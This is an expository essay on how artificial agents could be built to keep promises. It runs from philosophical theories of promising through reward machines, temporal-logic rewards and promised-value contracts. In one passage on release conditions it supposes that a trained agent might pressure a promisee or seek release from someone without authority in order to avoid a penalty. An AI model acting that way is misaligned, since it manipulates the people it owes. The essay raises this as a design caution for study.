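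It is hard to explain why the traveller, once home, should carry out a plan made in the desert. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen's answer is that the later self has an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolution when doing so is best for the person as a whole. But the later self is already home, and paying now will not make it any more likely that the lift took place. The later self can agree that the plan was excellent and still ask what finishing it would achieve.

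Resoluteness also doesn't distinguish a promise from a private plan, even though the traveller could drop a private plan to send the stranger a present without wronging anybody. And a resolute agent who lies well has a better plan, which is to promise the reward and keep the money, so McClennen's theory leads to honesty only where deception would not work.

### Constrained maximisation

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tries to derive promise-keeping from self-interest. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to cooperate with people who are similarly disposed, because having it brings the most utility one can get from dealing with them. Second, once a person has this disposition, it is rational to act on it. Someone who does so is a *constrained maximiser*, who pursues their own good but passes up gains from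 cheating such partners.

Parfit denies that acts are rational whenever they come from an advantageous disposition. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he adapts an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who knows what the drug does, sees that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational, but while it lasts, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On the view Parfit rejects, burning them is rational too, which is very hard to believe.

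A further example concerns the timing of the benefit. Two people live on a desert island, and one of them keeps threatening to set off a bomb unless the other obeys. The victim escapes this slavery by becoming a person who ignores all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. Parfit considers three versions of Gauthier's principle:

| When it is rational to act on a disposition | The coconut | A promise one could break secretly |
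|---|---|---|
| It was reasonable to acquire it | Refuse, and die | Keep it |
| Acquiring it has made one's life go better overall | Refuse, and die, if the disposition once saved one's life | Keep it |
| Having it now makes one's life go better | Hand over the coconut | Break it |

Any version that requires people to keep inconvenient promises also requires some of them to die for a coconut. The last version avoids this, but trustworthiness is useful mainly during negotiation. When it is time to perform, a person who could cheat quickly and secretly would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to cheat.

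In his 1994 article, Gauthier instead evaluates ways of deliberating by their whole effect on a person's life, including the opportunities they open up. A farmer whose way of deliberating will lead to helping in return can sincerely assure the neighbour of this and so gets the harvest in, while a farmer who decides each act separately can't sincerely give that assurance. Gauthier's test for honouring an assurance is whether, at the time of performance, doing so leaves the person better off than if they had given none. Someone who carelessly promises to meet a friend for no important purpose, forgetting that they need the time to prepare for a crucial interview, may therefore break the promise. But someone who offers $100 for an object that the seller would have sold for $50 must pay the $100, provided the object is worth that much to them.

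Parfit finished his paper in 1994 and did not take Gauthier's latest work into account, so the coconut example does not directly refute this test. However, the test handles risk poorly. Suppose someone agrees with a neighbour to toss a coin, and she will receive 150 if she wins and pay 100 if she loses. The bet is worth 25 to her on average. If she loses, paying leaves her 100 worse off than if she had never agreed, so by this test she should not pay. Anyone who foresees this will refuse to bet with her. By the same test, an insurer should not pay a claim larger than the premium, even though insurance exists to cover such claims.

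The test also fails to support keeping the promise to the dying friend. If the promisor got nothing in return, keeping the promise leaves them worse off than if they had never made it. Gauthier might not object, since he writes about "assurances" precisely to keep the morality of promising out of the discussion. But constrained maximisation therefore covers exchanges and leaves out promises made as a kindness.

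Gauthier and Parfit disagree about whether an act can be irrational independently of how the agent deliberates. Both accept that truth is a separate standard for beliefs, so a false belief stays false even if holding it is useful. Gauthier thinks actions have no such standard, so the best way of deliberating determines which acts are rational. Parfit replies that claims about rationality are themselves true or false. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, the belief would be useful but false. Parfit's argument is stronger. Gauthier establishes that people do well to be the kind who keep their word, but he does not show what reason the traveller has to pay once home.

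### Utility over whole courses of events

A more direct answer is that the agent cares about keeping its promises. Let $H$ be a complete history, meaning everything that happens from beginning to end. A history-dependent utility assigns a number $U(H)$ to each such history, and the agent, having lived through part of it, picks the act with the highest expected utility given that part. For promises, a simple version is

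$$U(H) = W(H) - \lambda\, B(H),$$

where $W(H)$ is the value of everything else, $B(H)$ is the number of commitments the agent has broken, and $\lambda$ is how much it would give up to avoid one breach. Released and expired commitments do not count.

Once home, the traveller gets 900 by paying and $1000-\lambda$ by not paying, so they pay if $\lambda$ is above 100. If the stranger had given them the lift as a favour, paying would still yield 900, but not paying would yield the full 1,000, so they would keep the money. The lift adds the same 1,000 to both options, so it doesn't affect the choice. The traveller pays because of the promise, and so doesn't commit the sunk cost fallacy that people often accuse promise-keepers of, which is paying because they have already received something. With the same utility, the promisor would pay the museum even though the dying friend gave them nothing.

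$\lambda$ does not represent guilt the agent expects to feel. The pill that removes guilt would leave $B(H)$ at 1, so this agent has no reason to take it. The agent can also make sincere promises without any special resolve, because it will prefer to keep them when the time comes. However, a Markov reward can express these preferences only if the state records the promise.

This utility shows that step 1 is ambiguous. If the "outcomes" an agent can still bring about are only future events, the step begs the question against anyone who cares about keeping their word. If they are complete histories, the traveller can still bring about one in which they kept their promise, so step 2 is false for a traveller who values that.

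A critic can object that this rescue is too easy, because every possible way of behaving maximises some utility over histories. Take any rule $\pi$ that prescribes one act in each situation, and define

$$U_\pi(H) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every act of the agent in } H \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ prescribes,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Someone who follows $\pi$ always gets the maximum utility, 1. The rule could be to keep promises except on Thursdays, or to abandon every plan halfway through. If such utilities are allowed, we can't predict or criticise an agent's behaviour on the basis that it maximises utility over histories. Bradley and Stefánsson make a related point about the coin toss. If the description of the outcome includes the chances each child had, Hammond's principle is formally satisfied, but the philosophical idea behind it may not be.

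The idea would be empty without limits on which differences between histories may count. The philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) proposes treating two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Whether somebody kept their word plausibly meets this test, while the day of the week does not. The formula above applies such a limit, because the past enters it only through $W$ and the record of commitments. It therefore rules out the Thursday exception unless Thursdays affect something else of value.

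The formula also makes predictions if $\lambda$ stays fixed from one decision to the next. An agent that gives up 100 to keep one promise must give up 60 to keep another of equal weight, and must stop giving up anything once the promisee releases it from the promise. An agent that does neither is not maximising this utility, even if another function fits its behaviour.

Because $B(H)$ adds up breaches, the agent would break a promise to one person to avoid breaking two promises to others later. Someone who thinks that they owe each promise to a particular person may reject this trade. We can't say what the record should contain, or whether breaches can be added up at all, without an account of why promises bind.

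### What the agent would have to keep track of

John Rawls's "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955) treats promising as a practice defined by rules, like baseball. A batter who has had three strikes can't argue that a fourth would be best for everyone this time, because the number of strikes is part of the game. Similarly, people can ask whether promising is a good practice, but someone who has made a promise can't decide whether to keep it just by asking what would be best overall. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) adds that those who willingly take advantage of a just practice owe it to the other participants to do their part.

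An agent built on this account would record whether its words counted as a promise under the rules, whether the practice is just, and whether one of the practice's recognised excuses, such as duress, applies. The rules contain no exception for promises that nobody else knows about, so the promise to the dying friend is binding. A common objection is that the account treats the general public, who keep the practice going, as the victim of a broken promise, when breaking this one seems to wrong the friend in particular.

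T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that the duty to keep a promise arises when one person deliberately leads another to expect some act, knowing that the other wants assurance about it, and both understand this. The first person must then perform the act unless the other consents to the act not being done or there is some special justification. To follow this account, an agent would need to record what assurance it gave, whether the promisee wanted it, and whether the promisee later consented to non-performance. It would not need to check whether the promisee still expects the act when it is due. The promisee's death therefore does not cancel the duty, because the promisee wanted assurance and received it.

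Critics charge that Scanlon's account is circular. The promisee needs a reason to expect performance. If that reason is that the promisor will be obligated to perform, and the obligation exists only because the promisee expects performance, then each depends on the other already existing. Scanlon's defenders therefore need another basis for the expectation, such as evidence that the promisor already intends to act.

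Owens thinks that a promise primarily transfers authority. On this view, people have an interest in having the right to decide what someone else does in some matter, apart from any interest in knowing what that person will do, and a promise gives them that right. The agent would record who holds authority over which of its acts and whether the holder has released it. Critics doubt that authority is worth having when it brings neither information nor any other advantage. The case of the dying friend raises a further problem because the person who held the authority no longer exists. Either the right survives without a holder, in which case nobody may be able to release the promisor, or it passes to someone else, such as an heir.

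The accounts also disagree about what happens when the promisee does not believe the promise. Suppose a man with a long record of unpaid debts promises to repay his sister, and she lends him money without expecting to see it again. Scanlon's principle does not require him to repay her, because he has given her no assurance, though he may owe her repayment on other grounds. He is bound by his promise on both Rawls's and Owens's accounts, on the first because he has made a valid move in the practice of promising, and on the second because she has acquired the right to require repayment. Under a utility that tracked only expectations, keeping the money would not count as breaking a promise.

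## Reward machines: rewards that remember what was promised

The accounts of promising disagree about what an agent should record, but all of them call for a record, and training can use it only if the reward depends on it. A reward machine does both jobs. It is a small automaton that runs alongside the environment, changes state when certain events happen, and sets the reward according to its current state. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the device together with a learning algorithm. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, later gave a cleaner definition. Its simplest version has five parts:

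- a finite set $U$ of machine states, plus terminal states that end the episode
- a start state $u_0$
- a finite set $P$ of event labels, such as "promise" or "return"
- a transition function $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$, which gives the next machine state
- a reward function $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$, which gives a number

Here $u$ is the current machine state and $\sigma$ is the set of labels that apply to the current step. A separate *labelling function* $L(s,a,s')$ computes $\sigma$ from the world state $s$ before the step, the action $a$, and the world state $s'$ after it.

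The reward can depend on the distant past, yet it is Markov over the pair $(s,u)$ of world state and machine state. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in that pair. The environment moves to $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. The step from $s$ to $s'$ fixes the labels, and the labels and $u$ together fix the reward and the next machine state $u'$. The earlier history has no other way in. The Bellman equation becomes

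$$Q^*(s,u,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\Bigl[\delta_r(u,\sigma) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',u',a')\Bigr],$$

with $\sigma = L(s,a,s')$ and $u' = \delta_u(u,\sigma)$. Keeping the drill can now have two different values in one physical state, because the machine may be in either of two states.

### A machine for the drill

The drill example needs a reward machine with two working states, "free" and "owed". The machine starts in "free". A promise to return the drill moves the machine to "owed", while a gift leaves it in "free". Returning the drill still lowers the reward by 2, and keeping a lent drill now lowers it by 5.

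| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | gift | free | 0 |
| free | promise | owed | 0 |
| free | return | end | −2 |
| free | keep | end | 0 |
| owed | return | end | −2 |
| owed | keep | end | −5 |

In "owed", returning the drill gives −2 and keeping it gives −5, so the agent returns a borrowed drill. In "free", returning it gives −2 and keeping it gives 0, so the agent keeps a drill it was given. The designer wanted both choices, and any penalty above 2 leads to them. The penalty corresponds to $\lambda$ in the history-dependent utility, the amount an agent would give up to avoid one breach.

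The machine also handles the harder case, in which the agent chooses whether to borrow the drill or accept it as a gift. Suppose borrowing earns 1, accepting a gift earns 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Borrowing and returning the drill then gives 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and accepting and keeping it gives 0. Both unwanted sequences score lower. Borrowing and keeping gives 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, and accepting and returning gives −1.8. No Markov reward on the physical state could rank both wanted sequences above both unwanted ones.

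The earlier bonus of 3 for returning a borrowed drill also led to the right choices, but bonuses and penalties differ in how they affect the agent's willingness to make promises. With the bonus, each drill borrowed and returned brings a net gain of 1, so an agent that can borrow repeatedly will make promises it has no use for. With the penalty, each loan reduces the agent's reward by at least 2, so an agent that gains too little from having the drill won't borrow it. An assistant trained this way might learn to avoid making any commitments. The designer therefore has to reward useful promises separately, as the extra 1 for borrowing does here.

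### Release, conditions and deadlines

Suppose the agent promises instead to bring the drill back within a day if the neighbour asks for it before Sunday. The machine needs one more state, "waiting", for a promise whose condition has not yet come true.

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | promise | waiting | 0 |
| waiting | the neighbour asks | owed | 0 |
| waiting | Sunday arrives | free | 0 |
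| waiting or owed | the neighbour releases the agent | free | 0 |
| waiting or owed | the agent returns the drill | free | −2 |
| owed | a day passes without a return | free | −5 |

The promise expires without penalty when Sunday arrives, but it is broken if a day passes after the request. An agent that puts off the return until the last possible step chooses between a reward of −2 for returning the drill now and −5 for breaking the promise one step later. It returns the drill if $5\gamma > 2$, that is, if its discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.4.

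A release spares the agent a loss of 2 in reward, so training encourages it to seek releases. It may ask politely, wear the neighbour down, or get someone with no authority over the promise to say that it no longer matters. The "release" label must therefore apply only when the speaker has the authority to release the agent. In the last row, a breach returns the machine to "free", as if nothing had happened, so a designer who wants the agent to make amends has to add more states.

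The machine also has no clock. It can count down to a deadline with one state per step, which uses a lot of states for a promise due in a month, or something outside it can supply an event when the time is up. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) take the second approach in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*. They write events as formulas with time intervals, such as "within the next two seconds", and a monitor evaluates the formulas while the episode runs. They recommend short intervals because it may be impossible to tell whether a formula about a whole episode is true until the episode ends.

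### A promise as a formula

Rewards that depend on the past are older than reward machines. In 1996, Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove considered a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had ordered it. They noted in *Rewarding Behaviors* that goals set by requests, unlike the fixed goals of classical planning, can be fulfilled, forgotten, preempted by others, or expire. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) points out that a robot with no record of orders may learn to make coffee always or never, like the agent that could not tell loans from presents. The paper's remedy is a variable that records whether an order is still unserved, much like "owed" for the loan agent.

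Bacchus and colleagues wrote their rewards in a temporal logic that looks only backwards, because a reward paid now should depend on what has already happened. Two of its operators are enough for a promise. The formula $\ominus A$ means that $A$ was true at the previous step, and $A \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} B$ ("$A$ since $B$") means that $B$ was true at some point and $A$ has been true ever since. A breach of the simple drill promise is then

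$$\text{keep} \;\wedge\; \ominus\bigl((\neg\text{return} \wedge \neg\text{release}) \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \text{promise}\bigr).$$

This formula is true when the agent now keeps the drill for good and had neither returned it nor been released from the promise between making the promise and the previous step. The designer attaches a reward of −5 to the formula.

To evaluate it, nobody has to store the whole history. A "since" formula is true now if its second part is true now, or if its first part is true now and the whole formula was true one step ago. For the promise, this gives

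$$\text{owed}_t = \text{promise}_t \;\vee\; \bigl(\text{owed}_{t-1} \wedge \neg\text{return}_t \wedge \neg\text{release}_t\bigr).$$

One bit, updated at every step, is enough, and its two values correspond to the two working states of the drill machine. The algorithm in *Rewarding Behaviors* finds such bits automatically by working backwards from each reward formula to what must have been true one step earlier, and it adds the results to the state as annotations. The same logic can also express rewards for promptness. If the designer gives $r_1$ for fulfilling a request within one step, $r_2$ for fulfilling it within two and $r_3$ for fulfilling it within three, an agent that takes one step collects all three rewards, and one that takes three steps collects only $r_3$.

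*LTL and Beyond* shows how to translate temporal logic into reward machines, so a designer can write the formula and let a program build the automaton. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues warn that the resulting automata are typically large and can obscure the original task.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also report that one state is enough for any Markov reward. A reward that depends on the history needs more states, and a finite machine can produce it only if the relevant differences between histories can be described by a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. Such a machine cannot count without limit, but it does not have to count broken promises, because it can penalize each one as it happens and the return adds up the penalties. It would need unlimited counting if the penalty rose with every further breach and never levelled off.

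### Learning with the machine

Any standard algorithm can learn a policy over the pairs of world state and machine state. Because the designer wrote the machine, Toro Icarte and colleagues can also show it to the learning algorithm. After each real step, their method works out the reward and next machine state that would have followed from every other machine state, and trains the agent on all of these experiences. When the agent keeps a present, it receives a reward of 0 and also learns that keeping the drill in "owed" would have brought a penalty of 5, so it can learn not to break promises without ever breaking one. With tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each combination of state and action, the method converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

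The computed experiences are correct only if the world behaves the same way in both machine states. If the neighbour remembers the loan and becomes unfriendly, the world has changed, and that change belongs in $s$. The step with the gift then gives no information about what would have happened after a loan.

All this assumes that the policy receives the machine state as an input. An agent that sees only part of the world has to build its own memory, and which behavior is rewarded affects whether it succeeds. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to cross a grid along an invisible path, where a wrong step resets the agent's position. When only success earned a reward, an agent with one type of memory network (RetNet) succeeded 16% of the time. With a small extra reward for each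 step forward on the path, it succeeded 75% of the time. With an equally frequent reward for re-entering familiar squares, it succeeded 7% of the time. Frequent rewards helped when they were given for steps that required the agent to remember, but frequency alone was not enough. If the same holds in conversations, rewarding an assistant in the turn where a promise falls due should improve its memory more than rewarding pleasant replies throughout.

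### Recognising a promise

The drill machine needs the label "promise" to be supplied. In a conversation, a person or program has to decide whether "I'll look at the figures" was a promise, a plan or a remark about the next few seconds and, if it was a promise, whether the assistant later kept it.

The damage from mistaken labels depends on what the agent observes. An agent that observes only the machine state repeats every mistake. If the labelling function misses a loan, the machine stays in "free" and the agent keeps the drill. An agent that can correctly tell loans from presents, and is affected by the mistakes only through its rewards, is much less vulnerable. Suppose the labels miss a share $m$ of loans at random and mistake a share $f$ of presents for loans. Keeping a borrowed drill then reduces reward by $5(1-m)$ on average, keeping a present reduces it by $5f$, and returning either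 one reduces it by 2. The agent still learns to return loans and keep presents if $m$ is below 0.6 and $f$ is below 0.4.

That tolerance disappears if the mistakes follow a pattern. If the labelling function always misses promises phrased as "leave it with me", then $m$ is 1 for those promises, and the agent learns to break them while keeping the rest. More training data won't help, because the reward is wrong in the same way each time.

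In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) measured how imperfect labels affect agents that learn from images. A language model turns a written task into a reward machine, and a model that can interpret images supplies the labels. The tasks involve visiting objects on a grid, moving a simulated robot arm, and collecting objects in a 3D world. Because the labels can be wrong, the system keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it using the labels' known error rates.

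The same method would work for promises. Suppose 5% of turns contain a promise, and a detector flags 90% of promises and 2% of other turns. After a flag, the probability of "owed" is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 0.70.$$

The average penalty for keeping the drill is then 3.5, which is more than 2, so the agent returns it. It does so whenever the probability of "owed" is above 0.4.

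On one of the grid tasks, the agent had to visit six objects, red before blue and blue before green. The agents that Parac and colleagues trained succeeded 98% of the time, while agents whose rewards came from a model judging the whole task almost never did. When the researchers flipped 2% of the labels at random, success fell to 79%, and to 55% for agents that treated every label as correct. Small error rates add up because a machine can go wrong at any step. In a conversation of 20 turns, a 2% chance of a mistake per turn means a 33% chance of at least one.

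Performance fell most on a task where the robot arm had to close a drawer and a window and lock both. Agents succeeded 97% of the time with perfect labels and 53% with the model's labels. This was the only task that depended on recognising a closed drawer and a closed window, which the model labelled least reliably. It is harder to tell whether somebody has kept a promise to "go easy on" a colleague's draft than whether a drawer is shut.

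### Promises that are on no list

A reward machine has a fixed set of labels, but people can promise almost anything. Parac and colleagues report encouraging results on writing machines from descriptions. In 120 runs over 12 tasks, the language model produced a machine equivalent to the expert's in 114, and the other six were malformed. Given the experts' event labels, it got all 120 right. However, the researchers trained their agents on machines written by experts, so the agents' success rates above do not test the generated machines. The descriptions were also short, complete and available before the episode began, whereas a promise may take shape over several turns, with its condition in one message and its deadline in another.

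A general machine with numbered slots, each holding the text of one promise, would avoid the fixed list. Its events would be "the agent has done what slot 3 requires" and "the promisee has released slot 3". But the labelling function would then have to interpret each promise, which is the whole difficulty. The slots would resemble the written ledgers that some language models keep of their commitments.

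Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that somebody has to write a labelling function for every environment and extend it for new tasks. Their machines don't need one, because each transition has a condition on the world state itself, such as a range of coordinates. One of their algorithms also learns the machine, starting with a single state. Whenever the environment gives a reward that the current machine did not predict, the algorithm stores the episode and finds a new machine consistent with all the stored episodes. In the experiments, their methods matched existing reward-machine methods and did better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

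This saves real work for a robot whose state is a set of coordinates, but little for a conversation, whose state is text. The conditions Krug and Neider use are formulas of linear arithmetic, and no simple inequality picks out the texts in which somebody has made a promise. Learning the machine from rewards also works only if the rewards already depend on promises. For example, if users give lower ratings after broken promises, the algorithm might recover that pattern.

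User ratings are also noisy. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, existing methods for learning machines from noisy rewards either find no machine that fits or produce a huge one that treats the noise as part of the task. Stochastic reward machines give rewards drawn from a probability distribution instead of fixed numbers. In the paper's running example, a miner sells gold or platinum at fluctuating prices. The learning algorithm accepts a machine if every observed reward lies within a known distance of the predicted average, and in two case studies it clearly outperformed methods that ignore noise.

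The guarantee holds only if the noise is small enough for the algorithm to tell different rewards apart. Suppose ratings vary between 3 and 5 after a kept promise and between 1 and 3 after a broken one. The known distance from the average is then 1, and no single average is within 1 of all the ratings, so the algorithm can separate the two cases. Real ratings probably look more like a second case, where they range from 1 to 5 whether or not the promise was kept, and broken promises only lower the average. The distance is then 2, and an average of 3 fits every rating, so the algorithm need not separate kept promises from broken ones.

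### Many promises at once

The smallest single machine that can track $n$ independent promises, each either open or closed, has $2^n$ states. If two histories leave different promises open, some promise is open after one history and closed after the other. When that promise's deadline passes, the machine must give a reward of −5 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the two histories must lead to different states. With "waiting" as a third state for each promise, the number becomes $3^n$, or 59,049 for ten promises.

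The growth is less serious if the promises are independent. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues run several machines in parallel and reward the agent with a weighted sum of their rewards. Ten promises then need ten small machines, and the policy receives a list of their ten states. There are still $3^{10}$ combinations, so a table with an entry for each remains impractical, but a neural network can take the list as input and may generalise across combinations. The designer can also use the weights to make some promises more serious than others.

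A weighted sum cannot express every connection between promises. Suppose an assistant tells a user that it will finish either the summary or the translation by noon. Two separate machines, one for each task, would penalise it for leaving one undone, although it has kept its word. This promise needs a single machine that covers both tasks. Designers therefore have to know which promises belong together, and users can change this mid-conversation by saying that one task may replace another.

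### How much of the past to store

Fairness, like promise-keeping, depends on what happened earlier. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shop that hands out doughnuts. Who should get the next one depends on who got the earlier ones, and you can't tell that from the customers now at the counter. The paper considers a function that measures how well each person has done so far. It shows that a finite memory can replace the full history if and only if this function takes finitely many values and the histories leading to each value form a regular language. A finite memory can therefore track whether a given promise is open, but not how many doughnuts each customer has received, since that number can grow forever.

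In practice every run ends, but the memory needed may still be very large. In one experiment, a shop with five customers baked one doughnut per step for 100 steps. The customers' doughnut counts could take about 97 million combinations, whereas five open-or-closed promises have 32. The reward depended on the logarithm of each customer's count, so knowing only the differences between the counts was not enough to calculate it. In a second experiment, a bank had to grant similar numbers of loans to two groups, and the difference between the two totals was enough to calculate the reward.

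The best learner in the doughnut shop stored all the counts and also trained on experiences computed for other memory states, a method the researchers adapted from reward machines. An agent that stored the same counts but trained only on real experience did worse, so a complete record was not enough for learning to use it well.

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose letting the record fade. If $u_t$ is what a person receives at step $t$, the memory is

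$$Z_t = \gamma_p Z_{t-1} + u_t,$$

where $\gamma_p$ is a discount factor for the past. With $\gamma_p$ at 1, the memory is a running total that can grow without limit. With $\gamma_p$ below 1, it never exceeds $u_{\max}/(1-\gamma_p)$, where $u_{\max}$ is the most a person can receive in one step. At 0.9, a past benefit loses half its weight in about 7 steps, and at 0.99 in about 69.

Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten recipients, two of whom usually gained more from the resources than the others. Agents with a complete record learned to share fairly in episodes of up to 500 steps, but in episodes of 10,000 steps they were no fairer than agents with no memory. Agents with a fading record still learned fair policies in the 10,000-step episodes.

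A fading record would be a mistake for promises, because the agent would learn that it can escape a promise by waiting. If the penalty of 5 shrank by a factor of 0.9 at every step, after nine steps it would be lower than the cost of returning the drill, and the agent would keep the drill. At a factor of 0.99, this would take 92 steps. A promise machine instead keeps its memory small by deleting each promise when the agent keeps it, the promisee releases the agent from it, or it expires. The memory's size depends on how many promises are open at once, however long the conversation lasts, and a designer can limit that number by having the agent decline to make new promises when the memory is full.

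## Promised value and probabilistic commitments

A reward machine tracks which promises are open, whereas economists who study long-term contracts often track only how much future benefit one party still owes the other, as a single number. This number is the promised value, or "promised utility" in much of their literature.

### The value still owed

Let $w$ be the total discounted benefit a debtor owes, with $\beta$ as the discount factor. If the debtor provides a benefit $u$ now, the amount owed from the next period on, $w'$, must satisfy the *promise-keeping constraint*:

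$$w = u + \beta w'.$$

For a debtor who owes 10, with $\beta$ at 0.9, the constraint gives:

| Benefit now | Owed next period |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.11 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 5.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 |

All four rows are consistent with the promise. A debtor who provides 1 every period continues to owe 10, like a borrower who pays only the interest.

The first row shows a weakness of the equation, which a debtor could satisfy forever by providing nothing and letting the debt grow by a ninth each period. *Recursive Contracts and Endogenously Incomplete Markets* (Golosov, Tsyvinski and Werquin, 2016) rules this out by requiring the discounted value of the remaining promise to shrink to zero. This requirement is met automatically if the benefit per period has an upper limit. For example, a debtor who can provide at most 2 per period can never owe more than 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Starting from 10, it can skip six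 periods, which brings the debt to 18.8, but a seventh would bring it to 20.9.

In the main example, a planner insures people whose needs vary, and only each person knows how urgent their own need is. If the planner could observe needs, it could base each payment on the current need and ignore the past. Since it cannot, anyone could claim an urgent need every time, so the planner has to reduce a person's future payments each time they make such a claim.

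Suppose a benefit is worth 1.5 times its normal value to someone in urgent need and half its normal value otherwise, and both cases are equally likely. Any amount still owed is discounted by a factor of 0.9. The planner offers a person who is owed 10 a choice between 1.9 now with 9 still owed, and 0.1 now with 10 still owed. A person in urgent need who takes the first offer gets 1.5 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.95. A person not in urgent need who takes the second gets 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.05. The average is 10, as promised. Someone who falsely claims an urgent need gets 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.05, the same as for telling the truth.

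Two people with the same need today may therefore be due different amounts because they made different claims in the past. The promised value is all the planner has to know about that history, provided that needs in different periods are independent. If needs persist, this one number is not enough, because someone who lied yesterday has different prospects from those the planner's record implies.

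Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, used the same device for a principal who repeatedly hires an agent. The best contract has the same form in every period when the agent's expected future utility is a state variable.

### Why the original plan fails the Bellman equation

The Bellman equation relies on the rest of an optimal plan still being optimal when planning starts from the state the plan has reached. Plans that contain promises often lack this property. For example, an employer might get work done today by promising to pay a bonus tomorrow. Once the work is finished, the employer is in the position of Parfit's traveller. If it replans from tomorrow's physical state, it will not pay the bonus, even though paying it was part of today's best plan.

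*Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019) studies a general class of such problems, in which what is possible now depends on what will happen later. The solution does not satisfy the ordinary Bellman equation, but with an extra state variable the problem can still be solved one period at a time.

Promised value can serve as this variable. Let $C(u)$ be the debtor's cost of providing $u$, and let $K(w)$ be the lowest total cost of delivering $w$. Then

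$$K(w) = \min_{u,\,w'} \bigl[\,C(u) + \beta K(w')\,\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad w = u + \beta w'.$$

If $C(u) = u^2$, the lowest-cost way to deliver 10 is to provide 1 every period, at a total cost of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Providing 5.5 now and 0.5 in every later period also keeps the promise, but costs 30.25 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 32.5. Under the first plan, the debtor owes 10 again in the next period, so the solution to the equation is again to provide 1. The plan remains optimal because each period's problem now includes the debt.

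Marcet and Marimon summarise earlier commitments in a weight $\mu$. The debtor maximises its own payoff plus $\mu$ times the creditor's, and $\mu$ rises when the debtor has to promise more. In one standard model, an employer provides a worker with a steady income, but the worker is free to leave. When the worker gets a good outside offer, the employer raises $\mu$ by just enough to keep the worker, and the higher pay continues after the offer has gone. With $\mu$ in the state, the employer's objective is a Markov reward.

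Neither variable explains why the debtor honours the debt. Since $K(w)$ rises with $w$, the debtor could always save money by lowering the recorded number. Golosov and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that the planner can bind itself in the first period. McClennen's resolute agent would honour the debt without outside enforcement, but the equation gives the agent no additional reason to do so.

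Because promised value is a single number, it also specifies only how much an agent owes, not which act it promised. An assistant that promised to check a budget cannot make up for skipping the check by writing an equally valuable summary. Promised value therefore suits payments better than promises of particular acts.

### Contracts with a reinforcement learner

*Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi et al., 2024) applies promised value to a principal who pays a learning agent for costly work. The principal sees only the results, so before each step it announces a payment for each possible next state. The agent maximises its total expected payments minus its costs.

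In one of their examples, the agent faces two jobs. It can do the first at a cost of 1/4, which earns the principal 1, or skip it at no cost, which earns the principal nothing. Either way, the second job starts from the same state. Full effort on that job costs the agent 1/2 and always earns the principal 2, while a weaker effort costs 1/8 and succeeds half the time.

The principal has to offer at least 3/4 for success in the second job to get full effort. With a payment of 3/4, full effort leaves the agent 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, and the weaker effort leaves it 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/4. With any lower payment, the agent does better with the weaker effort than with full effort.

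If the principal's policy depends only on the current state, it makes this offer whatever the agent did before. It must then pay another 1/4 for the first job, and its total is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac14\right) + \left(2 - \tfrac34\right) = 2.$$

If the policy depends on the history, the principal can pay nothing for the first job and offer the 3/4 for the second only if the agent did the first. The 1/4 the agent gains on the second job covers the cost of the first, and the principal's total rises to 1 + (2 − 3/4) = 9/4. The agent ends up with zero whether it does the first job or skips it, and Bollini and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent follows the principal's recommendation.

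When the second job begins, the principal needs to remember only one number, the value it owes the agent, which is 1/4 if the agent did the first job and 0 if it did not. Bollini and colleagues define a *promise-form policy* as one that uses the current state and this promised value to choose the payments, the recommended action and then the next promised value. The policy is *honest* if each promised value equals the expected payment minus the agent's cost in the current step, plus the expected promised value in the next step. This is the promise-keeping constraint with no discounting. They prove that some honest promise-form policy always does as well for the principal as the best policy that uses the whole history.

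Policies without memory may earn less, and Bollini and colleagues prove that they are also harder to find. Finding even a nearly optimal policy among those that depend only on the state and the time step is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

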